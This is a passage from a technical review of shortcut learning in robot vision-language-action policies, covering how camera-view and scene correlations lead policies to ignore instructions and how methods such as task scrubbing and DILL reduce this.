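Xing and colleagues use a simple model to connect this structure to shortcuts. In it, the training data consist of two equally sized sub-datasets that share no tasks or views. As before, u is the task-relevant factor, here the object and its instruction, and v is the irrelevant one, here the camera view. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent.

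Write H(u₁) and H(u₂) for the entropy of u within each sub-dataset, in bits, and likewise for v. To identify a task in the combined data, one needs a bit to say which sub-dataset it comes from, and then on average (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2 bits to pick it out there. So

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2 and H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2.

The view identifies the sub-dataset and, by the independence assumption, reveals nothing further about the task. The mutual information I(u; v) is therefore exactly one bit. Xing and colleagues normalise it by the average of the two entropies. If C is the sum of the four within-dataset entropies, this gives

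2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

In the mug-and-bowl example, each half of the data has one task and one background, so C = 0 and the score is 1, which means the background determines the task completely. Suppose instead that each half has four equally common tasks and four equally common views. Each of the four entropies is then 2 bits, so C = 8 and the score falls to 1/3. The view still narrows eight tasks to four, but a policy needs two more bits to identify the right one. It has to get them from the instruction unless something else in the image supplies them.

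The score can also fall without making the instruction more useful. If each half had a single task filmed from 16 equally common views, C would again be 8 and the score again 1/3. But every view would still belong to only one task, so a policy could infer the task from the view, by a more complicated rule, and ignore the instruction without any loss. More varied tasks within each half would make that rule insufficient.

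Sharing tasks or views between the sub-datasets weakens the correlation further. Let K be the share of each sub-dataset's recordings that have a task also found in the other, plus the corresponding shares for views, so that K runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared). Xing and colleagues derive the bound

normalised mutual information ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K).

With K = 0, the bound equals 4/(C + 4). With C = 8, it drops from 1/3 to 1/5 when K = 2 and reaches zero when K = 4. The proof only works if both sub-datasets use the shared values equally often. Suppose two laboratories both film a mug and a bowl from the left and from the right, but one has the mug in 90% of its recordings and the left view in 90%, while the other has each in 10%. Everything is shared, so the bound is zero, but the true score is about 0.32 because the proportions are so different.

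All of these quantities measure the opportunity for a shortcut, not its use.

Xing and colleagues analyse a linear model to explain why a policy would rely on the view rather than the words. The model predicts the action from u and v, with weights that start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its factor and the action. Moving the two sub-datasets' views twice as far apart roughly doubles the view's covariance with the action, and therefore the change in its weight. Since the parts of Open X-Embodiment differ more in images than in wording, the model would learn to rely on the images first. This is a plausible reason for the Coke-can result, but a VLA policy is not linear and starts from pretrained weights. The argument also implies that policies should learn the right cue more easily when the tasks' object positions are far apart,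 but the simulated experiments do not support this.

### Bowl positions and camera views in simulation

For these experiments, Xing and colleagues adapted LIBERO-Spatial by removing one of its two bowls, so each scene had only one possible target. They made two sub-datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera angles. In the crossed test, they put the bowl in a position from one sub-dataset and filmed it from an angle from the other. The instruction and the visible bowl both indicated the right place, and only the camera angle suggested the wrong one.

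They trained three policies:

- Diffusion Policy is a small network that generates actions from images alone and receives no instruction.
- MiniVLA is a VLA policy with fewer than a billion parameters, which outputs actions as tokens in the same way as OpenVLA. It had no earlier robot training and no wrist camera.
- π0 started from its published weights, and the researchers fine-tuned it by training a small set of added weights.

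The study measured crossed-test success and also had people score a video of every trial. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly did what the camera angle suggested, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or unclear. A policy's shortcut degree is its average score across trials.

All three policies could rely entirely on the false cue, with no successes in the crossed tests. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset or moving the two ranges closer together reduced the shortcut degree and eventually produced successes. Adding bowl positions to each sub-dataset also helped the policies that take language instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this difference to Diffusion Policy's lack of language input. They also report that mixing the two sets of bowl positions across the table reduced shortcuts compared with keeping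 them in separate areas. This fits the idea that fragmented data are harmful, but the linear model predicts the opposite for a task-relevant factor.

The researchers chose the angles for each policy by searching for the range in which its behaviour changed, so the curves can't be compared between policies and don't show how much variation an ordinary dataset would need. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together also makes the training views more similar to those in the crossed test. That similarity could explain part of the rise in success. It explains the fall in the shortcut degree less well, since a policy that failed only because the view was unfamiliar would not be especially likely to move to the other task's bowl position.

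### Ten views for ten tasks

Adding camera views can also make a policy worse. In one comparison, Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA on ten tasks from two camera views, with five tasks per view, and it had some success in the crossed test. When they gave each task its own view, for ten views in total, crossed-test success fell to zero on the same bowl positions and test views.

The reason is how much the view reveals about the task. With two views for ten equally common tasks, knowing the view narrows the candidates to five, and the normalised mutual information between view and task is about 0.46. With one view per task, it is 1. If the researchers had instead filmed each group of five tasks from its own five views, with every task seen from all five, it would have dropped to about 0.30. That helpful design and the harmful one-view-per-task design both have ten views, so the total number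 of views doesn't distinguish them. Each view in the harmful design also has fewer recordings, so thinner coverage may have contributed to the failures.

Some real datasets resemble the harmful design. In the CMU Stretch part of Open X-Embodiment, each scene has its own tasks. In a Berkeley dataset recorded with a UR5 arm, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. The lighting in the Language Table dataset also changes occasionally, but independently of the task, so it creates no false cue. The first two datasets violate the model's assumption that task and view are independent within a sub-dataset, so treating each component dataset as one block can understate the correlation.

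If someone recording demonstrations moves the camera only between tasks, the camera view becomes correlated with the task. Moving it within each task, and reusing the same positions for the next one, gives the same variety without the correlation.

### A third object on a real robot

Xing and colleagues repeated the two-view experiment with π0 on a real AgileX PIPER arm. In the basic version, a left-hand camera filmed 20 demonstrations of the robot putting a tissue bag on a plate, and a right-hand camera filmed 20 demonstrations of it doing the same with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table in every recording, so the policy couldn't identify the task from the objects present. When the researchers asked for one bag but used the camera paired with the other in training, π0 often picked up the wrong bag.

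They then tried two remedies. The first was to record a third object from both camera positions. The second was to use ZeroNVS, an image-generation model, to redraw every recorded image from the other camera's viewpoint, which required no new demonstrations.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Crossed-test success |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one view each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both views | 0 | 0.75 |
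| With synthetic images from the other view | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With the third object's recordings added, the training data still lacked the tissue bag task from the right and the snack bag task from the left, but the policy stopped using the view to choose between them. This is probably because each view now came with two instructions, so the view alone was no longer enough to predict the recorded movement. The policy had to use the instruction, and it could then apply what it had learned to the two missing combinations.

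This result also shows that a policy can ignore a substantial correlation in its training data. The measured shortcut degree was zero, yet if the third object made up half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information between view and task would still be 0.4, and the bound from the theory would be 0.6.

Although the synthetic images fill in the missing combinations, they worked somewhat less well. Errors in the generated pictures may explain this, but the experiment is too small to rank the two remedies. Each success rate comes from about 20 trials, ten in each of two crossed conditions, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 is four trials. The improvement over the original 0.2 is much larger. It is unclear how much of it came from linking the two views and how much from having more demonstrations, because the researchers did not test a third object filmed from only one side.

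### Swapping objects between scenes

Another way to break the correlation is to edit the objects instead of the view. Xing and colleagues cut the target object out of a recorded image, filled in the background, and pasted an object from the other sub-dataset in the same place, so that the recorded movement led to the new object. They also put the original object back elsewhere in the scene as a distractor, so that a policy couldn't succeed by going to the object that usually appeared in that scene.

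On the real arm, the researchers combined several false cues. The robot learned to put a banana on a plate from left-camera views with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon on a plate from right-camera views without one. Each training scene contained only one of the two objects, but the test scene contained both. Adding edited images lowered π0's shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25. In SimplerEnv, where the researchers fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful trajectories from the simulated RT-1 and Bridge set-ups, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

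So in simulation the policy still mostly did the wrong task after the edits. Xing and colleagues used a simplified editing method there because it is difficult to cut out objects cleanly across different robots and backgrounds. They report only the shortcut degree for it, not the success rate. The lower scores mean π0 reached for the requested object more often, but it may still have failed to complete the task.

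In the real-arm version, each training scene contained only one object, so the policy could also learn an easy rule, which was to pick up whatever was there regardless of the camera or the tablecloth. That rule doesn't determine which object to pick up when both are on the table, and the policy then falls back on the scene's usual task. Every edited scene contained two objects, so the edits removed this rule too.

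### From planted cues to large datasets

The researchers planted the correlation in these experiments, and in the simplest versions it was perfect. Xing and colleagues say they did not identify which correlations policies trained on the full Open X-Embodiment collection exploit, or which matter most. They also measured the variety of images and instructions, but not of object positions or grasps. Gerigk and colleagues later used the same two-view design to compare VLA policies, and only some of those policies followed the false cue.

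Even an imperfect correlation can cause failures. *CUPID* (2025) presents a method for selecting training demonstrations by their effect on a policy's performance. In one of its tests, a real Franka arm takes a book from a shelf. The demonstrations used two strategies equally often, but each strategy was more common with one background colour. With a white background, the policy often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials. After the method rebalanced the demonstrations, success rose to 84%. This was a diffusion policy, not a VLA, and the background influenced how it did the task rather than which task it did. But depending on an irrelevant colour is the same kind of fault, and this correlation was much closer to one a laboratory might record by accident.

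Larger experiments support the claim that the structure of the data matters as well as the amount. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 for new robots and changed only the mix of training data. Their mix included paired recordings of two different robots doing the same task with the same objects in the same layout. Like the third object filmed from both sides, these pairs keep the task fixed while something else changes. The mix improved average success on real robots by 22.5% over large, unpaired datasets. Varied recordings helped most with new camera views and appearances, while pairing helped most with new arms and grippers. However, the study measured success, not reliance on shortcuts, so the policies may have improved because they learned how one robot's movements correspond to another's.

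Ji and colleagues edited data on a larger scale than Xing and colleagues. They replaced the robot in recordings from 16 parts of Open X-Embodiment with up to nine other robots making the same movements, which produced 4.4 million trajectories. Fine-tuning OpenVLA and π0 on these data improved success by 24% to 45% on combinations of robot and gripper that the policies had not seen. In a separate simulation, adding other robots' appearance also made smaller policies less sensitive to changed lighting and partly blocked views when they controlled the original robot. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the edits make a policy attend to the gripper's position relative to the object instead of the arm's appearance. The policy would then rely less on shortcuts, but wider coverage of robot appearances could produce the same gains.

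Xing and colleagues also cite other developers' choices of data. The first policies from the Open X-Embodiment project used only 11 of its component datasets, and π0.5 relies largely on data collected elsewhere under more controlled conditions. This is weak support, because developers have other reasons to drop a dataset, such as poor demonstrations or a robot they don't intend to use.

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the shortcut study, comes closest to testing released policies. Moving a patch of light in the scene reduced OpenVLA's performance at predicting actions by 36%, and moving a drawer handle reduced it by 32%. Wu, Luo and colleagues attribute these drops to spurious correlations from pretraining. However, they did not trace either cue to a correlation in the training data, and a policy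 that processed the altered images badly would be just as sensitive to these changes.

Their remedy gives somewhat more direct evidence. At each step they erase the target object from the image, producing a second image ô, and compare the policy's action probabilities for the two images:

π*(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π(a | o, ℓ) · [π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | ô, ℓ)]^α.

The correction gives less weight to actions that the policy favours even when the target is missing, and α sets how much less. The policy needs no further training. Across nine SimplerEnv tasks, the best version of the correction raised OpenVLA's average success from 16.8% to 25.3% and π0's from 63.9% to 69.6%. The gains suggest that the rest of the scene was leading both policies to wrong actions. But OpenVLA still failed in about three quarters of trials, and Wu and colleagues did not record whether the failures that the correction fixed had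 been attempts at another task, as with the Coke can, or poorly aimed movements towards the right object.

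## Why models trained on the same data differ in following a false cue

A correlation in the training data lets a policy take a shortcut, but not every policy does. Gerigk and colleagues repeated the two-view experiment with several VLA policies, training each on the same two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with a different camera view for each task. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the other task's bowl location when it first closed. Under the largest of three view differences, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 100%, and neither ever completed the right task. SmolVLA, which is much smaller, never took the shortcut.

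### Backbone and earlier robot training

Gerigk and colleagues changed parts of SmolVLA to find the source of this difference. One variant kept the backbone, SmolVLM2, but started the action expert from random weights, which discards what it had learned from earlier robot data. Three others replaced the backbone with the older SmolVLM1, PaliGemma (the backbone of π0) or Qwen2.5-VL. The PaliGemma variant was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest average benchmark score of these backbones, yet its variant had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

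General ability is a poor guide to robot performance in some other tests too. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine vision-language models into policies by the same minimal method. On SimplerEnv, the smallest policy (1.7 billion parameters) succeeded in 60.4% of trials and the largest (31 billion) in 44.8%. On CALVIN, though, models that were better at answering questions about images also made better policies. The study measured only success, so it doesn't show which policies used shortcuts.

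Comparing the original SmolVLA with variants built on other backbones probably doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone. SmolVLA's action expert was trained on SmolVLM2's features, so the other variants presumably had to start with an untrained expert. The fair comparison is with the SmolVLM2 variant that also started with an untrained expert. Under the largest view difference, that variant's average shortcut rate was 17%, against 45% for the SmolVLM1 variant, but the standard deviations across three training runs were 28 and 26 points. In a second simulator, RoboTwin, both variants took the shortcut in every crossed trial, while the original SmolVLA never did. For these two backbones, earlier robot training seems to matter more than the choice of backbone.

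This fits the argument in *APT* that training from a randomly initialised action expert favours a vision-only rule. But earlier training on robot data is not enough to prevent shortcuts. π0 had far more of it than SmolVLA and still followed the view almost every time.

### The action margin

Crossed tests take many robot trials. Gerigk and colleagues therefore devised a measure, the action margin, that needs only starting images. They pair an image that contains one task's cue with the other task's instruction, and take h(x), the average of the action tokens' vectors in the policy's last layer. They compare it with two reference points from the trained pairs: c_task is the average vector for the instructed task with its usual cue, and c_cue is the average for the other task with its usual cue. The margin is

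m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin runs from −1, when the vector equals the instructed task's vector, to 1, when it equals the vector for the task the cue suggests. In the mug-and-bowl example, suppose the instruction is "pick up the mug", the wall is white, and the vectors have only two dimensions, with c_task at (0, 0) and c_cue at (10, 0). If h(x) is (8, 0), the margin is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, so the policy is probably about to pick up the bowl. If h(x) is (1, 0), the margin is −0.8. A margin of zero can mean that h(x) is halfway between the two tasks, as at (5, 0), or that it resembles neither, as at (5, 12), which is 13 away from both.

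Across 21 cases (seven policies at three view differences), ranking the policies by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83). Without ties, this value would mean that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 92% of pairs of cases. A strong link is unsurprising, since the last layer's vectors lead directly to the action, but it lets a developer who suspects a particular cue compare backbones without running a robot. It also shows that the cue already has an influence in the first frame, before the arm moves.

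### Where the cue enters the network

Gerigk and colleagues traced this influence with attention knockout. In each layer, an action token gathers information from the image, the instruction, the robot's state and other action tokens, with weights that sum to one. Knockout blocks one of these sources by adding a large negative number to its attention scores before the softmax function turns them into weights, as described in *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies the technique to π0.5. The inputs and the trained network stay the same. If an action token gives 60% of its attention to the image, 30% to the instruction and 10% to everything else, blocking the image leaves 75% for the instruction and 25% for the rest.

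The researchers blocked one source in one layer at a time and computed how much the margin changed:

Δm = m_full − m_knockout.

A positive value means that the source had been pushing the action towards the cue. In π0, SmolVLA and the SmolVLM1 variant, the image pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction then pushed the action back towards the right task in later layers. In the policies prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

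Knockout doesn't separate vision from language cleanly. Blocking the image also gives the instruction more weight, as in the example above, and image and instruction tokens may already have exchanged information before the action tokens read them. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, found such mixing in GR00T N1.7. They used two tasks whose instructions differ only in the landmark that identifies the right bowl, and replaced the internal vectors for one landmark with those for the other. Doing this before the module that connects the backbone to the action generator sent the robot to the other bowl in all 100 trials. Doing it after that module redirected the robot in only one of 100. At that point, redirecting it in most trials required changing any two of the landmark, the other instruction words and the image.

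### Task scrubbing

The knockout results suggest a remedy, which is to increase the instruction's influence by making visual information about the task less dependable during training. Gerigk and colleagues call their method task scrubbing. It adds a small classifier to the policy and works in four steps:

1. The vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, and the method averages these into one vector before the language model processes them.
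2. The classifier tries to predict from this vector which task the images belong to. Its cross-entropy loss, L_task, is high when it predicts badly.
3. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce L_task. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal on its way back to the visual part of the network, which therefore changes so as to increase L_task.
4. The whole policy meanwhile learns from the demonstrations as usual, with the loss L_action.

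The combined loss is

L = L_action + w L_task,

where w sets the strength of the scrubbing. Because of the reversal, the visual part of the network in effect minimises L_action − w L_task. *AdvDex* (2026) had already used gradient reversal in a VLA policy, to suppress visual signs of whether a recording came from a sensor glove, a robotic hand or a gripper. In task scrubbing the classifier predicts the task itself, so a developer doesn't need to know which cue is false.

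The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, but scrubbing did not remove task information from the visual features. New linear classifiers trained on the finished policy's features could still identify the task. The likely explanation is that the features keep changing during training, so any rule linking them to a task soon stops working, while the instruction remains a reliable indicator of the task.

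The table shows results in percent before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. The LIBERO rows are for the largest view difference. In RoboTwin, a two-armed robot puts a cube on a mat to its left or right, and the false cue is whether the background is brown or white.

| Test and policy | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
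| LIBERO: SmolVLA, untrained expert | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| LIBERO: SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| LIBERO: MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| LIBERO: π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| LIBERO: π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA, untrained expert | 0 → 45 | 100 → 0 | 95 → 50 |
| RoboTwin: SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 0 → 83 | 100 → 0 | 90 → 89 |
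| RoboTwin: π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| RoboTwin: π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

After scrubbing on LIBERO, π0 stopped taking the shortcut, and its success on the trained pairs barely fell. Scrubbing worked less reliably on π0.5. One of its three LIBERO runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and the model's success on trained pairs fell by 21 points on LIBERO and 40 on RoboTwin. Such losses probably occur because the classifier can use any visual difference between the tasks, including the position of the bowl, so scrubbing disturbs features that the policy needs as well as the false cue.

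Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed ALOHA robot, which had to put a cup on a left or right target. When only the cup's colour matched the task in training, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and succeeded in 77.5% of crossed trials. With a blue towel in the background as a second cue, SmolVLA took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials and succeeded in 47.5%. The SmolVLM1 variant took the shortcut every time. After scrubbing, the two policies succeeded in 92.5% and 100% of crossed trials with both cues. Each figure comes from one training run and 40 trials.

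These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each policy and simulator using crossed-test results from a single run. A developer who doesn't know the false cue can't do that, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing w from the trained conditions alone is an unsolved problem. They also tested only pairs of tasks, whereas a general-purpose policy learns hundreds.

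### Failures without a visible shortcut

SmolVLA's improvement on LIBERO is harder to explain, because scrubbing raised its crossed success from 10% to 73% even though its shortcut rate was already zero. The initial 10% partly reflects general weakness, since SmolVLA succeeded in only 62% of trials on the trained pairs. Weakness can't explain the RoboTwin result, where it succeeded in 98% of trained trials but 5% of crossed ones, again with no shortcuts, although both instructions and both backgrounds were familiar.

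The false cue may have disrupted SmolVLA's movement without redirecting it to the other task. Knockout showed that the cue affects the model's early layers, and an incomplete correction could produce an action that suits neither task, like the point (5, 12) in the example. In another experiment, Gerigk and colleagues replaced scrubbing with a penalty on the action tokens for attending to the image, and SmolVLA's crossed success on LIBERO rose to 67%. This supports the explanation, because reducing the influence of vision helped a policy that had no visible shortcut. The same penalty did little for π0 and π0.5, which still took the shortcut in 68% and 79% of trials.

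Scrubbing may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the choice of task. Each task had its own view, so making the tasks harder to tell apart in the visual features also makes the views more alike, which could reduce feature drift. SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone and vision encoder frozen, so the researchers had to add a small trainable module to its visual pathway. They don't report testing this module without scrubbing. SmolVLA's success on the trained LIBERO pairs also rose, by 12 points, which suggests that some of the gain was a general improvement.

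The shortcut rate can miss some of the cue's influence. If the arm hovers between the two bowl locations and never closes its gripper, the LIBERO rule doesn't count a shortcut, whereas Xing and colleagues would score the trial 0.5. If 90 of 100 crossed trials went this way and ten succeeded, the shortcut rate would be zero and the shortcut degree 0.45. The RoboTwin rule depends only on which arm's gripper closes nearest to the cube, so a robot that grasped the cube with the right arm but then moved it towards the wrong mat would not count as taking a shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues don't describe what SmolVLA did in its failed trials, so it is unclear how often this happened.

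Other studies have found many failures in which the policy chooses correctly. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), most policies built on vision-language models had the right intention in 80% to 100% of trials under several kinds of change, but completed far fewer tasks. When Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced a landmark's name with synonyms, success on one task fell from 100% to 67.6%. In 54 of the 81 failures the robot approached the right bowl, and in the other 27 it approached neither bowl.

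Policies more often choose the wrong task or object when the whole instruction is new. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) had one person label the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO tasks outside their training set. For about 72% of the failing instructions, the policy misread the instruction or picked the wrong object. For 22% to 23%, it reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move. A shortcut that selects the wrong task can't explain this second group.

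### Features that ignore the visual setting

Another remedy teaches the policy directly which visual differences don't matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, call their method DILL. They start with short clips from about 158,000 recorded trajectories and alter the viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. They then train two video encoders. The task encoder learns to produce similar vectors for the same clip under different alterations. The domain encoder learns to produce similar vectors for different clips under the same alteration. For each matching pair i, both minimise

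−log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ⁺)/T) ],

where zᵢ and zᵢ⁺ are the pair's vectors, s is their cosine similarity, T is a constant, and k runs over all pairs in the training batch. The loss is small when a clip's vector is closer to its partner's than to the others. A further loss discourages correlation between the two encoders' vectors.

The policy then learns from demonstrations with two extra objectives. From the current image and the instruction, it predicts the task encoder's vector for the next stretch of video. It also forms a representation of the current input that should be uncorrelated with the domain encoder's vector. The part of the network that outputs actions takes only the prediction and this representation as input. After training, the policy runs without the two encoders.

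Kim and colleagues tested DILL on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks. In training, five tasks appeared only from camera angles of 10° to 25° and the other five only from 55° to 70°. Besides the crossed test, they ran one from a new view halfway between the two ranges. All figures except the shortcut degree are success rates in percent.

| Version | Trained views | Halfway view | Crossed views | Shortcut degree |
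|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA policy | 68 | 22 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The same, also trained on the altered recordings | 82 | 10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| The same, also predicting ordinary video features | 76 | 24 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DILL without prediction | 50 | 62 | 62 | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66 | 62 | 58 | 0.05 |

Separating the task from the visual setting did much more to stop the shortcut than varying the images or predicting the future. DILL without prediction did slightly better in the crossed test than full DILL, and prediction mainly helped with the trained views. The ordinary policy lost 46 points at the halfway view, so an unfamiliar camera position can greatly reduce performance even when it doesn't point to the wrong task. DILL reduced both this loss and the shortcut.

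In a similar test on a real UR5e arm, the false cue linked the target's colour to the camera view. DILL raised crossed success from 29.7% to 80.2% and reduced the shortcut degree from 47.2% to zero. A version that used the task encoder's vector for the present instead of the future reached 83.3%, also with a shortcut degree of zero.

DILL and task scrubbing affect the network's features differently. Simple classifiers identified the viewpoint, lighting or noise from the ordinary policy's features with 64.4% accuracy, but from DILL's with only 25.4%, close to the 21.7% expected by chance. After scrubbing, however, the task was still easy to read from the visual features, so a policy can stop following a cue that its features still contain. DILL also requires developers to choose the visual alterations in advance and adds 42% overhead to fine-tuning. The crossed-test scores don't show which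 method works better, because the two were tested on different policies and different numbers of tasks.

With only the third-person camera, DILL averaged 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus across changes to the camera, lighting, background and image noise, while OpenVLA-OFT averaged 57.7%. DILL's lead comes from moved cameras (68.4% against 10.4%) and noise (68.7% against 49.9%); OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting and backgrounds. A wrist camera may help as much as DILL does. In Fei and colleagues' results, OpenVLA-OFT averages 78.7% on these four changes with a wrist camera and 57.2% without one. DILL's gains are weaker evidence about shortcuts than its crossed tests are, because its encoders had trained on the same broad kinds of change and the improvement could come from reduced feature drift.

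DILL scored 50.8% over all seven kinds of change, below OpenVLA-OFT's 55.8%. It did worst on rewritten instructions, where its success rate was 2.9%, compared with 81.6% on unchanged LIBERO. The crossed tests on LIBERO used the instructions from training, so a policy could pass them by treating each instruction as a fixed label for a task. DILL prevents the policy from using the camera view to select the task, but the policy still fails on most instructions with new wording.

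## Familiar scenes with new instructions

Crossed tests pair a trained instruction with a misleading view or background. The opposite approach keeps the training scene and changes only the instruction. If the policy still carries out the old task, the failure can't be due to an unfamiliar view or a displaced object.

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same LIBERO scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, policies' success rates fell to nearly zero, and OpenVLA-OFT's drop was particularly severe.

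### Blank instructions

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three policies without an instruction on all four standard suites. With instructions, these policies average 94% to 97% success. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a policy on LIBERO from images alone. The table gives success rates without language, in percent.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks | Average |
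|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| Trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |

Jiang and colleagues' simple LIBERO policy received the task number, but Lian and colleagues' policy received only images and still solved most of three suites by recognising the scene.

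LIBERO-Goal is the exception. Its ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that ignores the instruction does no better than chance, and training rewards using the instruction. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that when the instruction is gibberish or empty, OpenVLA-OFT falls back on a default task in this scene, such as turning on the stove, and succeeds only when that is the task being tested. Fei and colleagues describe the long tasks as the only suite on which a blank instruction hurt performance much, which conflicts with all of these results.

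Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a benchmark's scenes leave open. Their scene entropy is the uncertainty about the task that remains once the starting scene is known. If every task has equally many demonstrations, and K_s of the K tasks share scene s, it is

H = Σₛ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s.

Across the 40 LIBERO tasks, an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task remains once the scene is known. LIBERO-Goal alone contributes (10/40) × log₂ 10 = 0.83 bits of this, so in the rest of LIBERO the scene almost always identifies the task.

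π0's low scores without language might suggest that it depends on the instruction in the right way. But a blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and it can disturb a policy's movements whatever the policy has learned about words. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions but comparatively little to instructions that name objects absent from the scene. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, swapping the nouns in LIBERO-Object instructions for random ones barely affected π0.5's success at the original task (98.2% to 96.6%), while a random sentence reduced it to 64.9%. A better test is to give the policy a sensible instruction for a different task.

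### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark for this purpose. Its 50 tasks can be done in LIBERO's scenes, but the policies did not practise them there. Some require an object that was only background in training, some a different target or a new sequence of steps, and some an object absent from fine-tuning. The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot completed the new task or the old one. They also recorded the reach rate (they call it grounding), which is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object. All figures are percentages.

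| Policy | Reach rate | Completes new task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

π0 does the old task almost five times as often as the new one, so its sensitivity to a missing instruction did not mean that it followed instructions well. X-VLA's average hides a large difference between suites. It completed 47.6% of the new long tasks but less than 5% in each of the other suites.

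The same thing happens on real robots. *Encoded but Not in Control* tested two policies in six scenes, asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 completed the old task in 74.2% of trials and the new one in 5.8%. GR00T N1.7 completed them in 90.8% and 3.3%. The researchers could still read the new target from the policies' internal features, but they took those features from the instruction tokens, which already contain the object's name. The network therefore retains the name, but the policy may not have found the object in the image.

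*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to unchanged LIBERO layouts and sorts them by which part of the instruction changed. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a different object to move, its success rate was 29.3%, ranging from 0% to 80% across these tasks. When the instruction kept the object but named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate, π0.5 failed all 260 trials. A policy that ignored language would fail on every kind of change, so π0.5 must respond to some object names, at least in some scenes.

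### Removing the old object

In all of these tests, the object that the robot had moved in training is still on the table. Fang and colleagues therefore removed it from the 15 LIBERO-CF tasks that ask for a background object and kept the instructions the same.

| Policy | Reach rate, old object present → removed | New task completed, old object present → removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 → 31.9 | 1.1 → 14.4 |
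| π0 | 70.9 → 92.7 | 34.4 → 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 → 68.5 | 24.4 → 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 → 64.4 | 20.0 → 40.0 |

This experiment comes closer to a causal test than the others because the researchers changed only one thing in the image and kept the task the same. Success doubled when they removed the old object, even though its removal made the scene less like the training data. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, success should have fallen. Having fewer objects to choose from could explain some of the rise, but probably only a little, because a policy that picked at random among five objects would go from 20% to 25% when one was removed.

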